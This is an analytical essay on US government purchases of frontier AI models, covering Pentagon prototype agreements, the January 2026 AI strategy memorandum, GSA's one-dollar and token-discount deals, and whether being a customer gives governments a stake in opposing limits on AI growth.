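# Government purchases of frontier AI and the case for or against limits on its growth

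## What stake can a government have in AI growth as a customer?

Since 2025, governments have become large customers for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States is the main case. Its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has agreements with several of the companies that build the most capable models, and civilian agencies can buy many of the same models at heavy discounts. Over the same period, governments have faced calls for limits on AI, which are restrictions on training or releasing more capable models, adopted by one state or by several together.

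A government that buys frontier AI may have a conflict of interest if wanting better models leads it to argue against limits, at home and in international forums. But governments have other reasons to want AI to advance, most obviously rivalry with China, and being a customer does not by itself give anyone an interest in a product getting better. Many organisations run on twenty-year-old software and would be happy never to upgrade it.

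### Frontier models and why they keep changing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write software and answer questions about tax law without separate training for each task. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) applied the frontier label to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI when it gave all four an award in July 2025.

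The standard that matters to a customer is "most capable at a given time", which changes as models improve, but lawmakers tend to want a fixed standard. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to the state's new statute by the law firm Orrick, explains that a frontier model must be general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a composite index of capability, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. GPT-5 had the best score on the index when it came out in August 2025, but if that estimate is right, it fell below California's threshold.

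The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same data, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 onwards, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Fiercer competition explains much of this, since a developer that holds back a finished model risks losing customers to a rival. Developers can also release new versions sooner by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. OpenAI released four numbered versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

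AI companies retire older models as they release newer ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, or three for some specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. OpenAI also warns that customers' software may need occasional updates to keep working. A government that signs a two-year licence is therefore buying a series of models, even if it wanted only one.

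### How a government buys a model

Federal contracts normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchases. The Pentagon can instead use an other transaction agreement, a binding contract whose terms officials and the company negotiate largely from scratch. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, puts the Pentagon's commitments under such agreements at over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. Most of that money goes to prototype agreements, under which a company builds or adapts something and the Pentagon tests whether it works. Prototypes can include novel applications of commercial technology for defence purposes, so fitting an existing chatbot to military paperwork could qualify.

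According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these agreements are exempt from many of the usual requirements on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Defenders of the exemptions say that companies with no history of defence work would otherwise stay away. Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, states that fiscal law and the Procurement Integrity Act still apply.

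The step after the prototype matters more for dependence. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may give that company the production work without inviting other bids. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's guide recommends, but does not require, setting the criteria for success and the follow-on price beforehand. A pilot can therefore grow into a large purchase without further competition. But only two of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to use this shortcut, although Space Force officials thought it suited their software-heavy project.

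Announcements of such deals usually lead with the contract ceiling, which is the most that the government may spend. The amount it has committed or paid can be far less. In the glossary of USAspending, the federal database of awards, an obligation is a binding promise to spend and an outlay is money actually paid. In the glossary's example, a $10 million contract with three optional years at $1 million each has a potential value of $13 million, but the government has not promised the last $3 million until it takes up the options. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets began with a ceiling of $21.9 billion. By April 2025, after delays and a reduction in the programme, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that ceiling, GAO found. The four AI awards of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, so their $800 million total is also a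 maximum, and actual spending could be far lower.

Civilian agencies can buy from something closer to a catalogue, the GSA schedule, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* page describes it as a long-term government-wide contract through which companies offer commercial products and services at "fair and reasonable prices". Through its OneGov programme, GSA also negotiates software prices for all agencies at once. This creates a government-wide licence, or at least a government-wide price, that agencies can choose to use.

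GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated in November 2026, lists two kinds of price that followed the one-dollar offers of 2025 (SI is "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI). Google charges each agency 47 cents for Gemini until February 2027, however many people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic discount tokens, the small units of text by which developers meter use, by 50 per cent until December 2028 and 40 per cent until January 2029 respectively. Agencies that buy tokens still pay more with every task, and GSA warns them that usage costs can grow quickly. Spending on tokens is the better guide to how much an agency relies on a model, because the agency has to keep deciding that the work is worth paying for.

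Most of these offers are made through a reseller. An agency may also use a model through its cloud provider or in another company's software. CDAO described access through Ask Sage, a platform behind an Army workspace for language models, and through models embedded in data systems such as Advana and Maven. An office can therefore rely on a frontier model without having a contract with the model's developer.

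### Customer, investor, regulator

A government can be an AI company's customer, investor or regulator, and its interest in growth differs in each role. As a customer, it gains when the product does its job at a price it can afford. As an investor, with shares in a developer or public money in data centres, it gains when the business grows, even if no government employee uses the product. As a regulator, it is responsible for the product's effects on everyone else.

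A government can hold more than one of these positions at once. California regulates frontier developers under its 2025 statute, and its agencies can also buy from those companies because the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts extend to state and local governments. The federal government may be a starker case. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government directive. A second-hand report is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, the federal government took some frontier models off the market while also being a customer for such models.

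A government's role as a customer can also overlap with its roles as investor and regulator. A prototype agreement pays a company to develop something, sometimes with shared costs, which is a little like investing. Contract terms can also regulate suppliers. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt policy paper from the Biden years, Eyre notes that President Roosevelt used defence contracts in 1941 to forbid racial discrimination by contractors, and that President Obama used federal contracts to require paid sick leave. Eyre wants agencies to use contracts with AI suppliers in the same way. The distinction is still worth keeping. A government that defends AI growth because it has backed the construction of data centres is acting as an investor, whatever software licences it buys.

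### What the customer wants

A government's stake in capability growth is what it would lose if that growth slowed or stopped. Capability growth means the continued release of more capable models, whether from more computing power (scaling), better methods or both. The stake depends on what the government hoped to get from its purchase, and there are at least three possibilities.

A government may simply want to keep using the models it already has. It could lose access if the supplier withdraws, the price jumps, or the developer retires the model. Limits on new models would not directly cause any of these. If anything, they would help, since developers retire old models as they launch new ones, and slower launches would give agencies more time between migrations. Limits could still threaten access indirectly, because a developer whose finances assume rapid growth might raise prices, or fail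 and stop offering the old model. That risk is real, but a government could address it with a guarantee of supply.

A government may also want an advantage over rivals, and the effect of limits on that advantage depends on who accepts them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The highest-scoring open-weight models come from Chinese developers. If only American developers stopped and the followers kept up their pace, a lead of that size would be gone within months. If everyone agreed to stop at the same time, the leader might keep its lead for as long as the agreement held. So a government that cares about advantage has a strong reason to oppose limits that bind only its own developers, and possibly a reason to favour limits that also bind its rivals.

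Finally, a government may want more capable models because it has work that present models do badly or cannot do, and it expects later ones to manage. Limits on growth directly prevent it from getting those models, even if every rival accepts the limits and every existing service continues. Only a government with this kind of need has a stake in AI growth simply because it is a customer.

### The claim, link by link

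The claim that governments argue for AI growth because they buy AI can now be put as a chain:

1. Purchase leads to dependence.
2. Dependence gives the government a stake in capability growth.
3. The stake produces a preference against limits.
4. The government acts on that preference by arguing against limits abroad.

The story is true only if all four links hold. If each link had an illustrative 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 41 per cent chance of being true. A story can therefore be plausible at every step and still be more likely false than true.

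A government's dependence on a product is the money and time it would need to do the same work without it. Lock-in is a narrower kind of dependence, in which a customer stays with one supplier because switching costs more than staying. Eyre gives the example of egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers who move to a competitor, and suggests contracts with several providers as a remedy. An agency with four interchangeable suppliers could avoid lock-in and still be unable to work without frontier models. This broader dependence is what matters in a debate about limits, since lock-in mainly gives the supplier more bargaining power over the customer.

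Money obligated and paid (not contract ceilings) and heavy use in important tasks would be good evidence that purchases create dependence. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a government lost a model and had to manage without it. Unused licences or a quick, inexpensive replacement would be evidence against dependence. Falling back on a model four months behind the frontier does not sound like a serious loss, but the Pentagon may be unwilling to run Chinese models, and agencies cannot use new systems without security approval. The public record is also too unreliable to show directly when a trial has turned into reliance. The Pentagon reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description.

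The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from a government's dependence on AI to a stake in AI growth, because depending on a working tool is mainly a reason to keep it. To support that step, one would need budgets, plans or contract terms that assume better models than today's, or officials who can name a task that can't be done without them. Agencies that resist giving up an old version and complain about migration would be evidence against it.

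If a government does have a stake in AI growth as a customer, that stake would lead it to oppose limits only if it outweighed what the government hopes to gain from them, including the safety of its citizens and slower progress by its rivals. Strong evidence of this would be officials who cite their own use of the models as a reason to oppose limits, or a government whose heaviest users of the models are also the firmest opponents of limits. A government that buys frontier models and still restricts new ones would show that being a customer does not always lead to opposing limits.

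Advocacy abroad is the easiest part to observe because speeches, votes and refusals to sign are public. It is also the easiest to misread, because many of these concern disclosure duties or rules on how people use existing models, neither of which limits AI growth. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the California statute requires written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents. A developer can comply and still train a larger model, so a government that objects to such a law is not necessarily objecting to limits on growth.

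Even when a government clearly objects to limits on AI growth, its motive may be unclear. Comparing governments and checking when each took its position can help. If governments that buy little AI object as strongly as those that buy a lot, purchases explain little of the opposition. If a government held its position before it bought any AI, the purchase cannot have caused that position, though the purchase may have made it harder to give up.

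## What has the US military bought from frontier developers?

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop. The military had already used frontier models, and Anthropic said its first federal deployments, in national security, began more than a year before its award. The prototypes the companies built under the 2025 agreements became the basis of the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

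### The ceiling and the money

Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, and CDAO obligated about 1 per cent of that at signing. The Department of War's contract notice for Google lists an obligation of $1,999,998 from the research, development, testing and evaluation budget. HigherGov, a commercial database, lists the same figure for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase in entries titled by contract number (*HQ08832590014*, *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590015*). AIQ Phase is presumably the name under which xAI signed, since the other three recipients appear under their own names. Including OpenAI's award, the obligations at signing totalled just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

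HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026, lists total obligations to OpenAI of $1,999,999. That is one dollar more than at signing, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The database lists the same amount as the award's maximum value, so the other $198 million does not appear even as an option. The entries for the other three companies date from August 2025, so they don't show what happened later.

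U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, made its own one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes the agreement only as "AI platform training" and lists $3.5 million, all of it obligated. The Pentagon had committed less than $3.5 million under the OpenAI prototype agreement, though its ceiling is nearly sixty times that amount.

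These sums are a minimum, because the Pentagon also pays for models through resellers, cloud providers and other companies' software, and it may pay for classified work under agreements that public databases leave out. Still, $8 million is less than a thousandth of one per cent of a military budget close to $1 trillion, and it would be hard to infer much dependence from spending that small.

The Pentagon's four agreements cost about $2 million each, but the purchases they could lead to may matter more. HigherGov classes all four as competed, so a successful prototype could lead to production work without further bids. This may let the Pentagon quickly make much larger purchases from the four suppliers.

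### What the companies agreed to do

CDAO announced that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows. Breaking Defense (2025) illustrated the term with holiday planning, where a generative model can suggest an itinerary and hotels, and an agentic system could also make the bookings. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, and found the office's answer not fully transparent.

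The Intercept published much more detail in September 2026. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral observer of the company, but much of the article quotes the contracts directly.

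The companies had to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The contracts also cover repeatedly refining the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies provide access to their best language models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They also brief officials on how the models perform and how they expect frontier AI to develop. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on responsible deployment.

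Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world situations. The contracts also call for "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation" exercises, in which the companies try to predict the dangers of their own upcoming models. The stated purpose is to keep the next models or features from causing the Pentagon "strategic surprise".

The Pentagon is therefore taking advice from its suppliers about their unreleased products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, their forecasts so far have rested on little evidence and emphasised dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

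A company that sells models has an incentive to tell customers that the next one will matter a great deal, and a planner who hears this from four suppliers may start to want the next model before having a use for it. Purchases could therefore shape a government's views even if it did not depend on the models. But the papers establish only what the companies agreed to provide, not how many briefings took place or whether any official changed a plan because of one. Even if the Pentagon did not want better models, it would still want to know what was coming, because its rivals might get them too.

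Later versions of the contracts also add deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. If the public record is right, the Pentagon's obligations to OpenAI rose by only one dollar over roughly the same period. The Pentagon may be paying for the added work under another agreement, it may not have started paying for it by then, or the public record may lag behind the contract.

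### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January gives more detail on what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells senior leaders to make the military an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth names a budget reserve and the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, as sources of money, but gives no amounts.

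The passage headed "AI Model Parity" bears most directly on capability growth. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," Hegseth writes. He directs CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and he makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

Hegseth gave this order, the model parity rule, to CDAO, not to the companies. A supplier that misses the 30-day deadline therefore breaks no obligation unless its contract includes that deadline, but it risks losing the next competition. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, likewise presents the rule as a criterion for future acquisitions. Hegseth also gives the same status to benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which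 he means truthful answers free of ideological tuning.

The Pentagon must do much of the work of meeting the deadline. After a developer releases a model, officials have to test it, approve its security and connect it to military systems before anyone may use it. Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's security approvals quickly, and he is creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that will meet monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

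Thirty days would be a large change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts it with the 18 months that Microsoft took to offer GPT-4 in its top-secret government cloud. That installation was difficult because it had no connection to outside networks, but Hegseth asks for rapid updates "across all echelons". The top model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a model that reached soldiers on day 30 would be more than halfway through its lead, and one that took 18 months would be many releases behind.

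The 30 days start when a model is publicly released, so the rule does not entitle the Pentagon to a model that its developer has held back. The Pentagon would still comply with the rule if developers stopped releasing new models, so any interest it has in the growth of frontier AI must come from the reasons behind the rule.

One of those reasons is rivalry. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He is writing about how quickly the military adopts AI, so someone could agree with him and still support an international limit on training. But officials who accept this trade-off for adoption may more readily accept it for development too.

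The memorandum may change less than it promises. Forecast International, citing Patrick Tucker of Defense One, notes that it is the Pentagon's third AI strategy in about four years and that many of its themes are familiar. Some parts seem new, including the 30-day rule.

### Any lawful use and fewer refusals

Hegseth's memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Frontier developers publish usage policies that forbid certain applications of their models. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it.

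R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes one critic, Dalton, who called the separate 90-day deadline for objectivity benchmarks unrealistic. Dalton also feared that the clause, together with CDAO's power to release data, would end data ownership within the department, because a contractor could use intelligence data for any lawful purpose. Dalton seems to have read the clause backwards, since Hegseth complained that suppliers restrict what the military does with their models and did not ask for suppliers to have more freedom with military data. But what contractors may do with the data will depend on the final wording of each contract, and the government has published little of it.

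Removing a usage policy does not remove every obstacle, because developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found that an updated OpenAI contract among the released papers, labelled P00003, had a clause that sought a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, OpenAI and the government recorded their agreement to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.

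OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesperson told Biddle that the released document was an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and no document in the release is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the signed version contained the clause, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It remains unclear what the two sides signed, but there is little doubt that the military asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording.

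This is evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused fewer requests, but not that it wanted a more capable one. OpenAI could lower an existing model's refusal rate without training a successor, so a limit on capability growth would not prevent that change.

### Classified networks

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, just as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI later published additional wording under which the ban covers deliberately tracking Americans through commercially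 acquired personal data.

Those restrictions are hard to reconcile with a demand for any lawful use, unless they mostly forbid what is already illegal. The released papers do not resolve this. The amended OpenAI contract has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but little can be concluded from this because the government had not yet released the contracts for those companies' classified work.

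Under the amended contract, OpenAI also places engineers with the military to help staff set up and use the system. These engineers can work at combatant commands and in other settings that support warfighting. Staff who rely on a supplier's engineers as well as its model would find it harder to switch suppliers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and defense officials to discuss emerging capabilities, privacy and national security. This would give suppliers another regular channel to the Pentagon.

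On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies for classified networks. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists eight: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The Pentagon plans to integrate their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its security categories for classified systems.

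The Pentagon said that the agreements with eight suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", its term for lock-in. But if it wanted to replace one frontier model with another of similar ability, it probably had far fewer than eight suppliers to choose from. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and xAI had taken part in the 2025 awards for frontier developers. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle supply much of the cloud computing on which other companies' models run. Reflection had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote.

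The memorandum also requires programme managers to enforce modular designs, with documented connections between parts, so that another company can add or replace a component without the original contractor's help. This should make it easier to drop a supplier and to install each new model as it appears. Hegseth gives the second benefit, replacement "at commercial velocity", as the reason for the requirement.

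Warren's main complaint, in her letter of 6 July, was that Pentagon officials had disclosed little about the agreements beyond the fact that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the terms differed between companies, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and which safeguards applied to surveillance and autonomous weapons. She gave Hegseth until 20 July to answer.

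She is a political opponent, and some of her letter is argument, such as her suspicion that the Pentagon used the new agreements to pressure Anthropic. But the secrecy she describes does make it hard to judge what the military bought. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot check whether the 30-day rule binds any supplier, what happens when a developer retires a model, or how much the Pentagon has promised to spend.

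Warren also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who said the agreements would let military personnel "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority". Michael describes the aim in terms of rivalry. He may well have in mind particular tasks that present models do badly, but he does not name any in the statement.

### GenAI.mil

The military's broadest use of frontier models seems to be GenAI.mil, an in-house platform open to all of its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* implies that it launched in December 2025, the month before the memorandum. Google's Gemini was the first product on the platform, according to Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a reseller's promotional post. Stocktwits' *Pentagon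 Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*, from a site for investors, reported plans to add xAI's models in early 2026 for work with sensitive but unclassified information. Hegseth's memorandum calls for leading models at every level of classification.

By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had used AI tools "in only five months", according to the Pentagon announcement that Warren quotes. GenAI.mil had opened about five months earlier, so the figure may refer to that platform. If it does, more than two in five of the people with access had tried it, which is fast uptake for any large organisation.

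Figures in the same announcement suggest that most of them used it lightly. It reports "tens of millions" of prompts from the 1.3 million users. Even 100 million prompts would average about 77 per person over five months, or fewer than four a week, and 20 million would average less than one a week. Many people will have joined late, and a minority may use the platform all day, but an average this low looks more like people trying out a new tool than a workforce that depends on it. The employees had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, though it would be more useful to know whether those agents do important work than how many there are.

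Officials also have reasons to push usage figures up. In the memorandum, Hegseth orders CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and says these measures will largely decide which efforts receive resources. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. A commander may therefore adopt a model to protect a budget. High use under such rules is weak evidence that the work needs the model, though it could still create dependence over time as staff forget older methods or the Pentagon stops paying for them.

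Warren objects that the Pentagon cited only the amount of use as proof of success. Suppliers have claimed more concrete benefits elsewhere. OpenAI says that state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. This vendor figure for civilian office work may not apply to the military, but time saved is a closer measure than usage of what a government would lose without the tool. At the end of her letter, Warren asks how the Pentagon chooses a model for a given job and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different providers' models.

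## What did the one-dollar federal licences lead to?

The prices that civilian agencies pay for many of the same models are public. In August and September 2025, GSA announced OneGov agreements that let a whole agency use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok for a dollar or less. By November 2026, agencies had to pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, at a discount, while Gemini and Grok still cost less than a dollar per agency. The switch to token pricing is an early test of whether a cheap trial makes a government dependent.

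### The agreements

The table combines GSA's original announcements, its August 2026 list of all its software deals (*OneGov IT*), and the prices it listed in late November.

| Supplier and product | First price | Dates of that price | Who may buy | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | August 2025 to 30 September 2026 | Federal agencies at first; now also state, local, tribal and territorial governments | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
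| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | August 2025 to 31 October 2026, after extensions | All three federal branches at first; now also state, local, tribal and territorial governments | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 to 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Federal agencies | First price still applies |
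| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 to March 2027 | Federal agencies | First price still applies |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | Until March 2027 | Federal agencies | First price still applies |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year | Dates vary | Federal agencies | Multi-year discount when combined with Microsoft 365 (August list) |

GSA has given two different prices for Claude. In August 2025 it announced a price of $1 per agency, but a year later it was listing $1 per user. An agency buying access for 10,000 staff would pay $1 under the first price and $10,000 under the second, though either is close to free.

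The one-dollar licences gave agencies limited versions of the products. GSA announced a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, with unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for only the first 60 days. Agencies could then buy credits for those models, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft. In *OneGov Initiative*, Carahsoft advertised Claude as including Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates", but limited the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet base models. This excluded Opus, Anthropic's most capable line when the deal began. For Grok, GSA described an upgrade path to subscriptions with higher usage limits and closer alignment with federal security standards.

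Many agencies may therefore have become used to models below the top of each supplier's range. An agency whose work went well on Sonnet has a reason to keep it but has not yet found a need for anything better. Sales of the paid extras would be a good measure of how many agencies wanted more than the basic offer.

### Paying by the token

OpenAI's second agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. GSA obtained a 50% discount on token use across ChatGPT models, with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, as it explained in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The tools on offer include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Verified government bodies get the same discount on Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders, but pay the standard price for Daybreak Red, which covers vulnerability research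 and exploit testing.

GSA announced Anthropic's 40 per cent discount on 27 October, while the Pentagon was still excluding the company from defence contracts, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) noted. The discount applies to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the interface that other software uses to call the models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reported that it covers every Claude model Anthropic offers to government customers. Anthropic said that agencies could buy directly at once and that the discount would extend to purchases through cloud providers in the coming months.

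Both agreements take a percentage off a list price that the developer sets. GSA described OpenAI's terms as "stable, discounted pricing", but did not mention a cap on the list price in its announcement. If OpenAI charges more for its next model, agencies that move to it will pay more, even at half price.

Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff paid $1 for a year's access to a model and pays by the token the following year. On each of 250 working days, every employee sends the model 50,000 tokens and receives 10,000, or roughly 37,000 words in and 7,500 words out, which is fairly heavy use. Over the year the agency sends 125 billion tokens and receives 25 billion. At illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, input and output each cost $500,000, for a total of $1.0 million. A 40 per cent discount would reduce the bill to $600,000, and a 50 per cent discount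 to $500,000.

The example uses round prices rather than any developer's actual rates, which differ from model to model, but it gives a useful sense of scale. An increase from $1 to $600,000 comes to $60 per employee per year, which is tiny next to a salary. A tool would be worth that much if it saved each person a couple of hours a year. An agency could be annoyed by the new bill and still pay it without much thought, so the bill would be weak evidence that the agency was trapped.

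Averages can hide large differences in use between employees, though. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Forrester analyst Tracy Woo warns that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of costs. If 500 of the 10,000 employees in the example ran software agents that used 20 times as many tokens as their colleagues, the discounted bill would rise from $600,000 to $1.17 million, with those 500 accounting for just over half. Gartner, another analyst firm, said that token prices make budgets hard to predict because suppliers explain too little about how they count and bill tokens.

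Charging per user is more predictable but can cost much more. In January 2026, Google Cloud (2026) quoted prices of $7 to $60 per user per month for different editions of Gemini Enterprise on a British government marketplace, with the standard edition at $35. At that price, 10,000 users would cost $4.2 million a year. American agencies may well get better terms, but they could face a bill of this kind when Google's 47-cent offer ends.

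OpenAI's customers face a similar jump in cost later. The agency in the example would save $1.8 million a year from the waived licence fee, more than its whole token bill. If OpenAI restored the fee and ended the discount in January 2029, with other prices unchanged, the agency's annual cost would rise from $500,000 to $2.8 million.

### Access, use and savings

Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. By September GSA put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The federal civilian workforce is smaller than that, so the total probably includes military personnel or counts people twice when their agency has ordered two products.

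These figures measure access. An agency that pays a dollar to cover its whole staff adds all of them to the total, including those who never log in. Even the suppliers don't consistently distinguish users from people with access. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson spoke of over a million "users" in federal, state and local government. Weeks later, the company wrote that more than a million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT.

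Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring use. According to MeriTalk, the company claims that weekly active users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold between February and October 2026, and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Anthropic gave no starting numbers, so the eightfold increase could mean a rise to 8,000 weekly users or to 400,000.

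FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* reports that GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, described his first year as one of "experimentation" and said "we" were close to being able to claim a million hours of work saved in that year. It is unclear whether he meant GSA or the whole government. A million hours would average about 17 minutes per person for the year if he meant everyone with access, but far more if he meant only GSA, which has a much smaller staff.

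Reports about particular tasks are more persuasive, although they come from the suppliers. OpenAI says that Georgia's Department of Revenue used to need as much as two weeks to digitise a tax form and now needs 15 minutes. According to Anthropic, as reported by Business Today, 71 per cent of the 34 developers in a four-week pilot at Utah's state agencies reported saving at least 20 hours. If such results hold up widely, agencies would lose a real benefit by giving up the models. But existing models already do these tasks, so agencies would not lose that benefit by waiting longer for the next model.

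GSA also claims that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion as of September 2026, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements. By late October it had raised the AI figure to about $1.6 billion. GSA did not explain its calculation in the September announcement, but it may have multiplied the number of people with access by the list price of a licence. Divided among 3.5 million people, $1.4 billion comes to $400 each, close to the $420 standard price of a year of Gemini Enterprise. The match may be a coincidence. If GSA did calculate the savings this way, most of the total is money that agencies might never have spent, since few would have bought full-price licences for every employee.

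### The argument that cheap trials create lock-in

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in procurement law, criticised the one-dollar deals in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop quotes her calling the price "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk". In her view, the real costs come later, when the agency has reorganised its work around the product and has to negotiate a renewal.

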